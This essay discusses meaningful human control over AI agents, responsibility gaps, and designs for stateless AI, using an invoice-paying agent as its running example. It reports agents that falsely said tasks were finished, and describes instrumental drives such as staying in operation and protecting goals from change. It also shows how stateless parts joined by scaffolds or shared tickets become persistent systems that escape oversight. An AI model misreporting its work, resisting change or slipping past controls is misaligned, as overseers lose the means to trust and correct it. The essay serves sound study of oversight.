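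Fischer and Ravizza hold that a person is responsible for an action only if they had "guidance control" over it, which has two conditions:

1. The mechanism that led to the action was moderately responsive to reasons. Given strong reasons to act or not to act, it could recognise them and bring the person to follow them, in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances.
2. The mechanism was the person's own, in that they had taken responsibility for it. They saw that their decisions affect the world and that others may react morally to them because of this, and they based both beliefs on evidence.

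Someone who sees a person in the street needing help, but cannot go outside because of severe agoraphobia, fails the first condition. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons but fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add the case of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. This person knows that the method is random, has chosen to rely on it, and cannot blame the coin for the result.

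Fischer and Ravizza's theory concerns mechanisms inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to mechanisms that include other people and machines, and treat an autonomous system as part of the means by which humans decide and act. They turn responsiveness to reasons into a condition called tracking, and ownership into one called tracing. A system must meet both to be under meaningful human control.

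### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires a decision-making system to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", in a way that others can demonstrate and verify. The condition applies no matter how many layers of software, hardware or organisation separate the human from the effect.

They define responsiveness with an idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that knowledge has to follow the truth across possible situations as well as match it in the actual one. Suppose a weapon system reports whether children are present at a target. It tracks that fact if two statements are true of it:

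- If no children were there, the system would not report any.
- If children were there, the system would report them.

The system's behaviour must also track the relevant humans' moral reasons for or against the attack, so that if those reasons were different, its behaviour would change to match. Probabilistic systems can meet this condition, but someone has to decide how reliable they must be for the purpose.

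Getting the right answers is therefore not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies without error. Most of its wolf pictures had snow in the background and the husky pictures did not, so the classifier had learned to detect snow and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The invoice agent made the same kind of mistake. It had paid correctly in the first week, but it was not tracking whether the supplier had really asked to change its bank details. After it stored the note that such changes were acceptable, it would have paid the new account either way.

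The condition is more permissive than it first appears. The reasons must be human, but they need not be the operator's, so a system can be under control because it follows the reasons of its designers or of legislators. The reasons also need not be good. If a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and still uses it for an unlawful attack, the weapon is under meaningful human control, and the commander is culpable for what it does.

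People can also improve tracking without improving the machine. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still meet the condition on a road that has none. Similarly, a firm could let its agent pay only accounts that a clerk has already registered.

### Tracing

Philosophers use "tracing" to explain why a drunk driver is responsible for a crash. At the moment of the crash the driver may be unable to respond to reasons at all, but their responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to cases with several people and a machine. Their condition requires at least one human, among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, who does both of the following:

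- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world;
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions toward them because of those effects and because of their own role.

The same person has to satisfy both parts of the tracing condition. In the paper's main example, the programmers of a weapon know its limits well but feel no responsibility for its use, because they assume that military commanders will make the morally important decisions. The commanders accept that those decisions are theirs, but they overrate what the weapon can do because they lack training or experience. Together the two groups have the necessary knowledge and sense of responsibility, but no individual has both, so nobody satisfies the condition. The authors conclude that there is a responsibility gap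 even though nobody meant to misuse the weapon.

The same could easily happen with the invoice agent. The vendor's engineers may know that the agent applies stored notes too broadly, but consider payments the customer's responsibility. The finance manager may accept responsibility for every payment, but believe that the agent confirms each change of bank details with the supplier. Naming the manager as responsible in a contract would not help, because the manager would still not know what the agent does. The vendor would have to explain the weakness, and the firm would have to give the manager the training and time to act on it.

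On this account, tracing is therefore meant to ensure that somebody in the chain is able and motivated to prevent the harm, as well as to find someone to blame. Operators have a duty to check, before they rely on a system, that it will let them do what they ought to do. Designers have a duty to make that check feasible.

### High autonomy with human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that people can and should combine greater autonomy with human control and responsibility. Neither of their conditions for meaningful human control requires a human to be close to the action in space or time. They therefore disagree with critics of autonomous weapons, such as Peter Asaro, who think a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens.

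They also reject the opposite view, which they attribute to Mark Roorda, that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's existing targeting procedures. A procedure can require a commander to assess an autonomous weapon without making the commander able to do so. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider, including whether the enemy could tamper with the software and whether staff could switch the weapon off immediately. They agree with the critics that the robotic weapons of 2018 could not track the relevant reasons on a real battlefield, and they would permit high autonomy only if technology and institutions improve and systems are limited to suitable operations.

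Several practical arrangements lie between approving every action and approving none. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, reviews attempts to turn meaningful human control into working rules for weapons, vehicles and surgery. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini distinguish three policies for weapons. Under "boxed" autonomy, a human confines the system to set limits. Under "supervised" autonomy, humans watch throughout and step in when necessary. Under "denied" autonomy, a human controls every critical event. For the invoice agent, these would be a list of approved accounts with a spending cap, a clerk who watches the nightly run, and a clerk who signs off each payment. Only the last comes close to Article 36's original demand, and all three would allow the agent to keep its notes.

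### Whose reasons count

The tracking condition does not specify which reasons, or whose, a system should follow. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed ordering reasons by how close they are to the action. When a self-driving car steers right, the nearest reason may be the driver's intention to leave the motorway. More remote reasons are the plan to go home, the plan to go to bed early and the goal of doing well at work. They call near reasons "proximal" and remote ones "distal". Distal reasons can also come from people other than the driver, as traffic law does.

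*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) reports a simple rule that illustrates the idea. The system should follow the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. In the example given, a driver named Lucy wants to drive manually, and the car lets her. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction, the car takes back control because her wish now conflicts with the more distal reason of safety. By the same rule, an invoice agent would ignore a manager's instruction to pay a new account immediately if the firm had a standing policy of telephoning the supplier first.

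Veluwenkamp (2022) objects that this literature confuses two kinds of reason. A motivating reason is the consideration on which someone acts, and on a common view it consists of their beliefs and desires. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain, she has a motivating reason, but if no rain is coming she has no normative reason to take it. Theories of guidance control have to be about normative reasons. People with an irresistible addiction act on their desires, but they lack control because they cannot respond to the facts that count against taking the drug. A system built to follow what people intend would therefore leave out the responsiveness to normative reasons that made the theory plausible. A manager who believes a forged invoice is genuine intends to pay it, and an agent that tracked only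 this intention would pay it too.

This correction creates another problem. Supporters of the account want tracking to help show who is responsible. If a vehicle follows the driver's reasons, for example, the driver is responsible for what it does. But many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that a moral reason for one person is equally a reason for everyone. If so, the operator's normative reasons are also the designer's, and tracking them cannot show which of the two is responsible. Veluwenkamp considers three responses. Supporters could reject such theories, though the theories' wide acceptance makes this a serious drawback. They could return to motivating reasons and find another justification for the account. Or they could let tracing alone determine who is responsible and use tracking only to judge whether the system behaves well, which Veluwenkamp thinks is the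 most plausible option.

The last option fits the invoice agent well. Nearly everyone has a reason to want the money kept from thieves, so knowing that an agent responds to this reason doesn't tell us who should answer if it fails. A better candidate is the person who knew what the agent could do when they gave it the credential.

Kozlovski doubts that a system should follow normative reasons alone. A gambler who tells a self-driving car to drive to a casino, intending to gamble away a child's college fund, has strong reasons not to go, but it is far from obvious that the car should refuse. One proposal would set explicit moral limits on what a system considers, so that the car would avoid pedestrians but not evaluate its passenger's destination.

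Kozlovski is mainly concerned with reasons that do not settle a choice. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of a person choosing between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist. Neither may be better, but it would be odd to call them exactly equal and toss a coin. Kozlovski thinks such cases are common and that the proposals for tracking do not deal with them. He considers it absurd for a designer to give every reason a numerical weight and compute a result in a case such as deciding how to punish mutinous soldiers, where several responses are defensible and no unit exists for comparing justice with deterrence.

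Tracing also becomes harder when a system recommends giving an organ to one patient but the reasons would equally have supported another. The doctor who accepts the recommendation cannot explain why the second patient was passed over. Telling the doctor that the first patient was younger would not be enough, because other facts favoured the second. Designers could stop systems from making recommendations in such cases, but this would make the systems much less useful if such cases are common. Alternatively, designers could disclose the trade-offs they built in. Kozlovski leaves the solution to later research.

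Memory could make this problem worse. Suppose the invoice agent has enough cash to pay only one of two suppliers, a small business that badly needs the money or an older partner that has been patient for months. If it pays the partner and stores a note that partners come first, its choice becomes company policy without a human having decided on one. A stateless system would also have to choose, but its choice would not affect the next case unless a person carried it over.

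### Applying both conditions to a standing agent

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote mainly about weapons and cars, and neither of their conditions mentions memory. What the conditions imply for persistent agency therefore has to be inferred, and they seem to support opposite conclusions.

Tracking requires a lasting record of human reasons, which either the agent or a person can keep. Suppose that after the forged payment the finance manager tells the agent to phone suppliers before it accepts new bank details. If the agent no longer has this instruction the next night, it is no longer responding to the manager's reason. The agent could remember the instruction itself, or the firm could include it in the written instructions it supplies with every request, so that even a stateless system would receive it.

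The tracing condition becomes harder to meet as an agent accumulates state. At the start, a manager who has read the agent's instructions and seen it tested can say roughly what it will do. Six months later, its behaviour also depends on hundreds of notes it has written. The manager still knows that others will hold them responsible, but may no longer understand what the agent can do. The condition also allows for someone who is only in a position to understand, so it may be enough that the notes are readable and the manager has time to read them. The right to inspect the notes does not help if there are too many for anyone to read.

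Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to agents built on language models. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) uses the term "proxy gap" for cases in which a generative agent represents a user but acts with enough autonomy to weaken the user's knowledge and control. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed treatment. It discusses an imaginary "secretary agent" that runs continuously and handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. Approving every message would defeat the purpose of the agent, while reviewing overall patterns would often reveal harm only after it had happened.

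In their example, the agent declines meetings over a week, and each refusal is reasonable because the slot is taken or the topic is minor. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the refusals fall on students who want supervision. The head of the group is committed to mentoring and would reject this pattern, but it can't be seen in any single refusal. The agent also forwards an unpublished manuscript to several colleagues, each time for a good local reason, until the confidential text is circulating widely. In both cases the agent follows the proximal reasons well but not the distal ones.

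Such drift comes from a rule that favours earlier commitments over late requests, not from persistence, so a secretary that forgot everything after each message could produce it too. But that secretary could not notice that it had already turned away five students that week unless someone gave it the list. A system needs some record of earlier actions to respond to a moral reason that concerns a pattern of actions.

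Baum and colleagues propose that the human write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. The agenda sets out the agent's purposes, what the agent may and may not do, the values it should weigh when the rules don't cover a case, and when it must hand a decision back. The human later inspects what the agent did, finds commitments the agenda left out, and revises it. For example, the head of the group might realise only after seeing a week of refusals that supervision should have had priority.

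This cycle places three demands on the technology. The agenda must express reasons that allow exceptions, which a fixed list of rules would lose. The records must let a person compare a long series of actions with the agenda, so justifying each action is not enough if there are too many justifications to read. Revisions must reach the agent reliably and quickly, ideally without retraining the model. This last demand is related to the need for corrections to last, and the agenda is one way to meet it because it is a lasting document that a human writes and can change. The problem with tracing remains if the agent also keeps its own notes, since those could change its behaviour while the agenda stayed the same.

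Baum and colleagues also answer Veluwenkamp's difficulty about shared reasons. They argue that the reasons in an agenda apply to a person because of that person's roles. Even if everyone has some reason to care about students, the head of the group has a particular duty to these students as their supervisor. This works for a single person with a recognisable role, but Baum and colleagues leave out cases in which an institution is in charge or several people share the oversight. A firm that deploys an invoice agent would often be such a case.

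### Doubts about the responsibility gap

Much of the interest in meaningful human control comes from the fear of responsibility gaps, which Matthias and Sparrow first raised. Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, distinguishes between people who doubt that such gaps exist, people who accept that they exist but see little reason for concern, and people who think they are a serious problem.

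In the first group, Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues against both those who want to halt AI because of the gap and those who want to bridge it. Tigard thinks responsibility is more flexible than either camp assumes, and that existing practices can adapt to new technology. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, also concludes that autonomous AI causes no gap. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich reached a similar conclusion about weapons in 2019, arguing that the case for a gap wrongly assumes that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm, since being in command can itself be a form of control. The argument also applies easily to a firm that can grant, limit and withdraw a payment credential.

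Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, belongs mainly to the second group. Königs thinks that people who worry about gaps have not made clear when they occur, and that nobody has shown they matter very much even if they do. Wars and accidents already cause deaths for which no one is to blame, and people do not usually see the lack of a culprit as a further disaster. The second challenge is harder to answer in a case like the invoice agent's, where insurance could compensate the supplier whether or not anyone deserved blame.

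Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further and welcomes some responsibility gaps. In a tragic choice, every option sacrifices something important, and the person who chooses bears a heavy burden. People sometimes hand such choices to someone else, who then bears the burden instead. A machine would not suffer from it, so delegating to machines could spare everyone, provided people accept that nobody is fully responsible for the result. This argument supports delegating particular choices but gives little support to persistent agency, because a stateless system could make a tragic choice just as well. It also does not apply to deciding whether an invoice is genuine, which is not a tragic choice.

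If the sceptics are right that the responsibility gap doesn't exist or does no harm, preventing it is no reason to withhold agency from AI, but other reasons remain. A firm still has good reason to limit what its agent can spend, because the agent might pay thieves, regardless of who would be to blame. People can still use a machine to avoid a responsibility that is really theirs, which is Bryson's main concern and presupposes that someone is responsible. Concerns about privacy and security also remain.

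The responsibility gap is a weak reason for stateless design. Kozlovski discusses an imaginary executive, Herbert, who rejects a job applicant, April, on the advice of an accredited hiring tool. The tool is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good grounds to trust it and cannot see its reasoning. He did not know enough to deserve blame, and he cannot explain the tool's advice. If this is a responsibility gap, it arises even though the tool needs no memory, standing goals or authority of its own and a human makes the final decision.

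### How defenders reply

Some defenders answer that control is worth having even if there are no gaps. Veluwenkamp points out that even if someone is always responsible, it can be the wrong person, so designers should ensure that the right person has the kind of control that responsibility requires. In the later paper *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) calls the usual concept of a gap defective and divides it into epistemic gaps and misalignments of control. Roughly, epistemic gaps concern whether people can tell who is responsible, and misalignments concern whether the people who ought to have control have it. A firm could have both problems with an invoice agent even if somebody there was to blame.

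Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, respond that most sceptics address only one of several gaps. Besides who deserves blame, they ask whether people can explain their decisions to those they affect, whether officials can explain theirs to the public, and whether the people who build and use a system recognise their duty to prevent harm. The last of these seems to survive Königs's challenge best, because even someone who accepts that no one is to blame has reason to object if no one felt obliged to check the agent's notes.

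Another reply is that people can have a duty to answer for a harm without being at fault. Kiener, in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, assumes for the sake of argument that the gaps are real and asks whether someone could close one simply by declaring that they take responsibility. Kiener thinks people can make themselves answerable this way, meaning that they owe those affected an explanation without becoming blameworthy.

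Baum and colleagues, who include Kiener, make this part of their account of agents, which they call "strict moral answerability". The person in charge of the secretary agent owes an explanation for any harm of the kind their role required them to guard against, even if the agenda was good and nobody could have foreseen the harm. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer for an outcome only if they had a chance to respond to the reasons against it. Baum and colleagues reply that there are two kinds of chance. The head of the group had no chance to stop that particular message, but had many earlier chances to take precautions against messages of that type. If the technology fails to follow a sound agenda, its provider also has to answer, but this does not reduce what the user owes.

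This closes the gap only in a limited sense, because the person who answers may have a good excuse, and the law is left to settle who pays for the damage. A supplier whose money went to a thief might not be satisfied with an honest explanation. Baum and colleagues also admit that an agenda and a schedule of inspections can become oversight theatre, a display of control that changes nothing.

Baum and colleagues' standard tolerates autonomy, but they conclude that nobody should deploy a high-risk agent until developers can make one that people can inspect and correct. They cite a live test by Shapira and colleagues that catalogued eleven kinds of failure in deployed agents, including agents that reported a task as complete when it was not. Their conclusion would be a reason to withhold some standing agents until the engineering improves.

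## Proposals to build AI without lasting memory, goals or authority

Baum and colleagues would keep high-risk agents out of use until people can inspect and correct them. Other researchers would leave out some of what makes an agent hard to control. Three works describe how, each leaving out something different: open-ended tasks, memory and goals, or control over the program itself. All three give safety, not human responsibility, as their main reason.

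### Systems that finish a task and stop

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) proposes thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services, rather than the common picture of a single mind with its own goals. These services could include translating a text, designing a machine part or driving a car to an address that a passenger has chosen. Each delivers a limited result using limited resources and time. A translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it receives, and a far more intelligent translator could have the same goal.

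The time limit matters because of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Staying in operation, protecting its goals from change and acquiring resources would help an intelligent agent achieve a wide range of goals, so it is likely to pursue them whatever its final goals are. Drexler points out that these steps help only if the agent's goals concern the future. A system whose task ends with the current sentence would gain nothing from acquiring more resources, and developers optimising it for speed and cost would tend to remove such behaviour as waste.

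Drexler also separates learning from acting. A person who learns on the job keeps the memory, but a self-driving car can send its data to the manufacturer, which trains an improved driver centrally, tests it and sends it to every car. A thousand cars gather experience a thousand times as fast as one. The invoice agent's vendor could work the same way. It would collect cases of changed bank details from all its customers and release a tested update, while the firm's own copy kept no notes. The lessons would still last, but the vendor would check them before they affected a payment.

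Drexler treats persistence as optional and does not call for a ban on it. He argues that evolution made continuous existence necessary for animals, but engineers can start an AI system on demand and control what it retains by restarting it from a saved checkpoint. When several AI systems check one another's answers, he recommends using fixed copies without memory, because collusion would be harder for them. His model also allows agents, as long as they are stable and focused on a task.

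Drexler treats authority as a separate question, distinguishing tactical from strategic decisions. Humans are too slow to guide a defensive missile or compete in high-frequency trading, so competition will push people to hand such decisions to machines. For strategic decisions, speed matters less and mistakes do more harm. A system that could make an excellent decision could also offer a person several excellent options. American planners, for example, have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, even though it provides for a very fast response. He expects senior decision-makers to keep this kind of authority because they would gain little by giving it up. This forecast about what people will choose offers little protection in the invoice case, where a firm could easily regard nightly payments as routine.

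Drexler's main concern is the safety of very capable AI. He also values human oversight because it helps developers learn what people want. He does not argue that bounded services would make it easier to hold someone responsible when a service causes harm.

### A system that only answers questions

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more restrictive design, a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. Its world model generates theories that could explain the available data and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit the data well. The user supplies a question and a possible answer, and an inference machine uses the weighted theories to return the probability that the answer is true given the question.

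For the forged invoice, X might contain the invoice and the supplier's file, and Y might be the statement that the invoice came from the supplier. The system might return a probability of 0.2. It would not pay or hold the invoice, because it can only output a probability.

Bengio and colleagues think that an AI system can be a dangerous agent only if it has intelligence, a range of possible actions, and goals, meaning that it prefers some outcomes to others. They argue that removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control. Their design removes goals and also narrows the range of actions as a second line of defence.

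They restrict memory because they think goals depend on it. They argue that a goal is an arbitrary choice of what to value, and that a system needs a lasting state to keep track of that choice. Each query therefore goes to what they call a "fresh instance". The system may use working memory to read a long question, but it clears this memory before the next one, so two identical queries get the same result.

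Other parts of the design are meant to stop goals from forming during training. An agent trained by trial and error learns to change the world in ways that earn it a reward. The Scientist AI would learn from a fixed set of data and would not be rewarded or penalized for what happened after it gave an answer. Ideally, each question would have only one correct probability, so the system could not choose between answers according to their effects. Users could also ask about an imagined world in which nobody reads the answer. This is useful for questions such as election forecasts, which might otherwise influence the result they predict.

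This argument overstates the connection between memory and goals. Bengio and colleagues themselves say that a chess program has a goal, because it prefers winning to losing. The program does not need to remember earlier games to prefer winning, since its developers can build that preference into its code or training. Likewise, clearing a system's memory between queries would not remove any goal it had acquired in training.

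The design therefore depends mainly on the training method. Bengio and colleagues also expect simplicity to work against hidden agendas, though they say that the threat needs more research. The world model halves a theory's initial probability for each extra bit of information needed to state it, so a theory that contained ten bits of hidden instructions would start out 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, times less probable. Instructions for an elaborate plot would need many more bits.

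In 2025 the full design was still a research plan. The proposed first step was to adapt an existing model into a guardrail, a system that estimates an action's risk of harm and blocks the action if that risk is above a set limit. A firm could use one to check each payment its agent proposed, but the agent would still have its memory and goals.

They give safety as their reason, fearing that people could permanently lose control of highly capable agents, with consequences as serious as human extinction. They do not claim that a system without memory would make its users more accountable for how they use its answers.

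### Keeping the program in human hands

Memory plays almost no part in the third proposal. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, are concerned with who decides what a program does next. They work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and they define five levels of autonomy. An invoice system could operate at any of them:

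1. Simple processor: the model's output has no effect on how the program runs. It summarises an invoice for a clerk.
2. Router: the model chooses between paths that humans have written. It sends each invoice to a "pay" queue or a "query" queue.
3. Tool call: the model chooses a tool and what to enter into it. It looks up a supplier and fills in a payment form.
4. Multi-step agent: the model decides which steps to take and when to stop, using functions that humans have written. It works through the inbox until every invoice is paid or on hold.
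5. Fully autonomous agent: the model writes new code and runs it. It finds that a supplier uses an unfamiliar payment system and writes a program to connect to it.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to stop before the fifth level, full autonomy. They collected statements about AI agents from research, product descriptions, industry surveys and news reports, and sorted the claimed benefits and risks under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. Some benefits grow with autonomy, since a more autonomous system can do more with less guidance. But so do many risks, and the researchers found no clear benefit that required full autonomy. Up to the fourth level, developers control what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, stop it from contacting outsiders. A fully autonomous agent can write its own code and might find a way around such a limit.

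They support the case for human control with a false alarm from 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The computers were not agents and wrote no code of their own, so the example is better evidence for keeping people in charge of grave decisions than for drawing the line at the fifth level.

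It is also unclear exactly where that line falls. The scale places any model that creates and runs new code at the fifth level, but elsewhere the paper defines full autonomy as the ability to do this "beyond predefined constraints". An agent that writes and runs code inside a locked sandbox is fully autonomous under the first definition but arguably not under the second. The second fits the paper's argument better, because the argument is about the danger of agents that override human limits.

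Under either definition, the scale does not measure persistence. The standing invoice agent is at the fourth level however many notes it has written, so it would be acceptable under Mitchell and colleagues' argument. A system that wrote and ran one unrestricted program and then forgot everything would be at the fifth. Mitchell and colleagues come closest to discussing memory when they say that treating people consistently may require an agent to record and compare its interactions, which brings risks of surveillance. They mention accountability only in passing, as one of the questions that autonomous weapons raise.

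### From statelessness to responsibility

None of these works argues that its design would keep humans responsible. Anyone who cites them for that purpose is adding a reason of their own. The strongest argument for the added reason combines features from several designs:

1. Every task begins with a fresh request from a human.
2. People know what went into each task and can replay it.
3. No act depends on a history that no human has seen.
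4. The system has no continuing character that could take the blame.
5. Therefore, when a task causes harm, people can identify someone who asked for it, who could have known what went into it, and who cannot pass the blame to a machine.

Statelessness does not ensure that a system acts only on fresh requests, because a timer can call a stateless model every night. A designer would have to rule out self-starting action as well. A request can also cover far more than the person had in mind. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate their highest level of autonomy with two lines of code, in which the system writes a program in response to a user's request and then runs it. Similarly, a manager who types "pay everything that is due" has made a fresh request, but it could lead the system to pay a forged invoice. Requiring a request at least shows who set the task, but that person can be fairly blamed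 only if the task is narrow enough for them to foresee roughly what the system will do.

Replaying a task is difficult because present-day language models often vary their answers to the same input, whereas the Scientist AI would give identical results for identical queries. The vendor may also have replaced the model since the task was run, and a web page that the system consulted may have changed. The firm would have to save the model's version and settings, along with everything the system read. An investigator could then rerun the payment with a different account number and see whether the result changed. Replay is also possible with a standing agent if the firm saves a copy of the agent's notes before each payment, but a stateless system is easier to replay because there is less to save.

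Burgess notes that an AI agent combines a model, tools and services from different owners, and that the combination can change with every request, so there may be no traceable link between a decision and any particular human. Burgess thinks people could still locate the source of a behaviour if they specified in enough detail what each part is supposed to do. Stateless design would help, because a part that doesn't change between tasks is easier to describe. But Burgess also suggests that the law could extend responsibility to AI agents where tracing becomes impractical, which supporters of this argument want to avoid.

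The premise about unseen history is the most important one, but it is too strong. Every trained model depends on more text than anyone could read, and a clerk may attach a supplier's entire correspondence to a request without opening it. A narrower, more plausible premise is that no act depends on anything the system has written for itself since people last tested it. This would exclude the note about bank details that caused the harm in the invoice case. Tests would also stay informative for longer, because the system's own notes could not change its behaviour overnight.

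The premise about character concerns how people assign blame. An agent without memory can still have a name, and a company can sell it as a tireless digital colleague. People also blame "the computer" for mistakes by ordinary software that has no personality. A system without a history may be harder to blame convincingly, but a firm that wants to avoid blame could still point to the vendor or the model.

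With these corrections, the argument supports a more modest conclusion. If each task is narrow, a person requests it, and the firm saves the inputs, someone is in a good position to check the work and explain it later. The argument does not show that they will check it. For example, a clerk could submit a thousand invoices in an hour, each as a new request, without reading any of them.

### Taking the invoice agent apart

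The standing invoice agent has all the components of persistent agency, and the firm could remove them one at a time. Each removal gives some work back to a person. Suppose that the firm's supplier file contains the correct bank details, and that the agent would normally hold an invoice that did not match the file:

| Component removed | What a person must do again | What the firm loses | Effect on the forged payment |
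|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Keep the supplier file up to date and decide which exceptions become rules | The agent queries the same split bills and freight charges every month | Probably prevents it, because no note excuses the wrong account number |
| Standing goal | Decide which invoices need attention and in what order | The agent no longer looks for missing invoices or approaching deadlines | None, if someone asks it to pay the invoices in the inbox |
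| Standing authority | Approve and release each payment | Payments no longer go out overnight | Prevents it if the person compares the account numbers |
| Self-starting action | Start each run and see to the results | No work happens at night or during holidays | None, except that the money leaves in the morning |
| Continuing identity | Run the agent under their own name and login | It becomes harder to connect one night's run with another's | None, but it is clear whose run it was |

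Only two of the five removals would probably stop the payment. Removing standing authority is the more direct, because a person would have to approve the payment before the agent could make it. It is also the most burdensome. A firm with thirty invoices a month would barely notice the extra work, but a firm with thirty thousand would lose most of the benefit it wanted from the agent.

The firm would have to remove both the agent's memory and its authority to get back to a clerk who knows the grounds for a payment and can refuse it. If it removed only the authority, the agent might present the forged invoice with the comment that the change of bank details was acceptable, and the clerk would be approving a conclusion based on a note in the agent's memory that they had never read. If it removed only the memory, the agent could still be fooled by a cleverer forgery, and nobody would notice before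 the money had gone.

Removing the agent's continuing identity also makes responsibility harder to trace. An investigator who wants to know when the agent began accepting changed bank details has to connect its runs over several weeks. The firm could solve this by recording a lasting identifier for the agent along with the employee's name. This would let investigators identify the agent across runs without letting the agent use the identifier itself.

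### Partial limits

Firms can choose a middle option between a persistent agent and a fully stateless one by putting time limits on permissions, restricting what the agent remembers, or ending its sessions on a fixed schedule. Bengio and colleagues also mention milder measures, such as preventing an agent from planning far ahead or limiting it to a narrow set of actions.

When a permission expires, someone has to decide again whether the agent should have it. The firm could issue a payment credential that lasts one week, and a manager could review the week's payments before renewing it. This restores a duty to review, unless software renews the credential automatically. Time limits mainly reduce how long a mistake can continue. This expiry date would not have stopped the forged payment, because the credential would have been valid on the twenty-third. Limits on scope can prevent a mistake,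 and a credential that worked only for registered accounts would have stopped that payment.

Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) offer the most detailed recent proposal on memory in *What should AI forget?*. They asked 146 users of AI assistants about occasions when they had shared something and later wanted the assistant to forget it. The users described 179 incidents, which the researchers sorted into 15 categories. Some, such as emotionally vulnerable experiences and stigmatised activities, fall outside the usual lists of sensitive data. Because all the participants had wanted an AI to forget something, the survey shows what kinds of information people want forgotten but not how common the wish is.

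Xu and colleagues found gaps in existing assistants' memory controls. Users can turn memory off for the whole account, but then they lose its benefits. They can delete individual memories, but first they have to find out what the assistant has stored. They can also use a temporary chat, but they have to choose it before the conversation starts, and people often realise only afterwards that they have said something they want forgotten.

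The researchers therefore built a system called FENCE, which checks conversations before anything enters long-term memory. The user chooses categories once, and when FENCE detects one of them, the assistant can still use the information in the current conversation but by default stores nothing from that conversation. The user can override the rule in particular cases. Fifteen people tried both FENCE and ordinary memory controls. They described FENCE as more usable and trustworthy, and said they better understood what the assistant would remember. These results are encouraging about how people experience such rules, but the group was small and the study doesn't show how FENCE would perform in a business.

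Xu and colleagues want to protect privacy and do not discuss responsibility for an agent's acts, but a firm could use their method for other purposes. A rule that the invoice agent must never store anything about bank details would have kept the harmful note out of its memory without anyone having to notice it first. Under that rule, a person would also decide again how to treat changes to bank details.

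FENCE's method would need some adjustment for this. It excludes whole conversations, so if the agent handled fifty invoices in one session and one of them mentioned a bank account, the firm would lose the notes on all fifty. The firm could avoid this by giving each invoice its own session. The rule might also block useful instructions, such as the manager's order to phone suppliers about new bank details. The manager would have to put that order in the agent's written instructions instead.

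Alternatively, the agent could propose notes and a clerk could approve each one. This gives the clerk more control than a general rule, but it only works if there are few enough notes for the clerk to read. The clerk would also need to see how the agent might apply a note. A clerk who has just approved a genuine change might think the note "Changes to bank details are acceptable" is harmless, without realising that the agent would apply it to every later change.

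Fixed session lengths would limit the damage from a note that a clerk had wrongly approved. The firm could use the checkpoints that Drexler describes and restart the agent every Monday from a version it had tested. The note from the first week would then be gone long before the twenty-third. The note about the freight charge would also be gone, unless someone added it to the tested version. People could therefore decide each week which lessons the agent should keep. The remaining risk is a forgery that arrives in the same week as the bad note.

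### When stateless parts form a persistent system

The most serious objection to these designs, raised by their own proponents, is that a system can have a lasting memory and a lasting goal even if none of its parts does. Bengio and colleagues explain how someone could turn their Scientist AI into an agent, even unintentionally, by writing a program that repeatedly queries it for what an agent would do next to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, and adds the results to the next query. The Scientist AI would start afresh each time, but the program would keep a record of everything and pursue the goal for as long as it ran. Ordinary AI agents already combine a stateless model with such a program, called a scaffold, in much this way.

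Stateless systems can be connected in ways much less obvious than a loop in a program. Suppose the firm uses one stateless system to check invoices and another to pay them. In the first week the checking system closes a ticket with the comment "new bank details accepted". On the twenty-third the payment system searches old tickets for the supplier's name, finds the comment and pays the thief. Neither system retains anything, but the ticket has the same effect as the standing agent's note. Emails between agents could also have this effect, and so could the firm's ledger if a system treated one payment to an account as evidence that the next was safe.

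The firm therefore has to check the whole deployment, not just each part, for whether anything a machine produced in one task can influence an action in a later task before a person has read it and chosen to pass it on. By this standard, the two systems with the shared tickets are persistent, while a system that consults a supplier file maintained by a clerk is not. The standard is demanding because a firm cannot delete its ledger, and if machines write most of the entries, somebody would have to review them or stop the payment system from relying on them.

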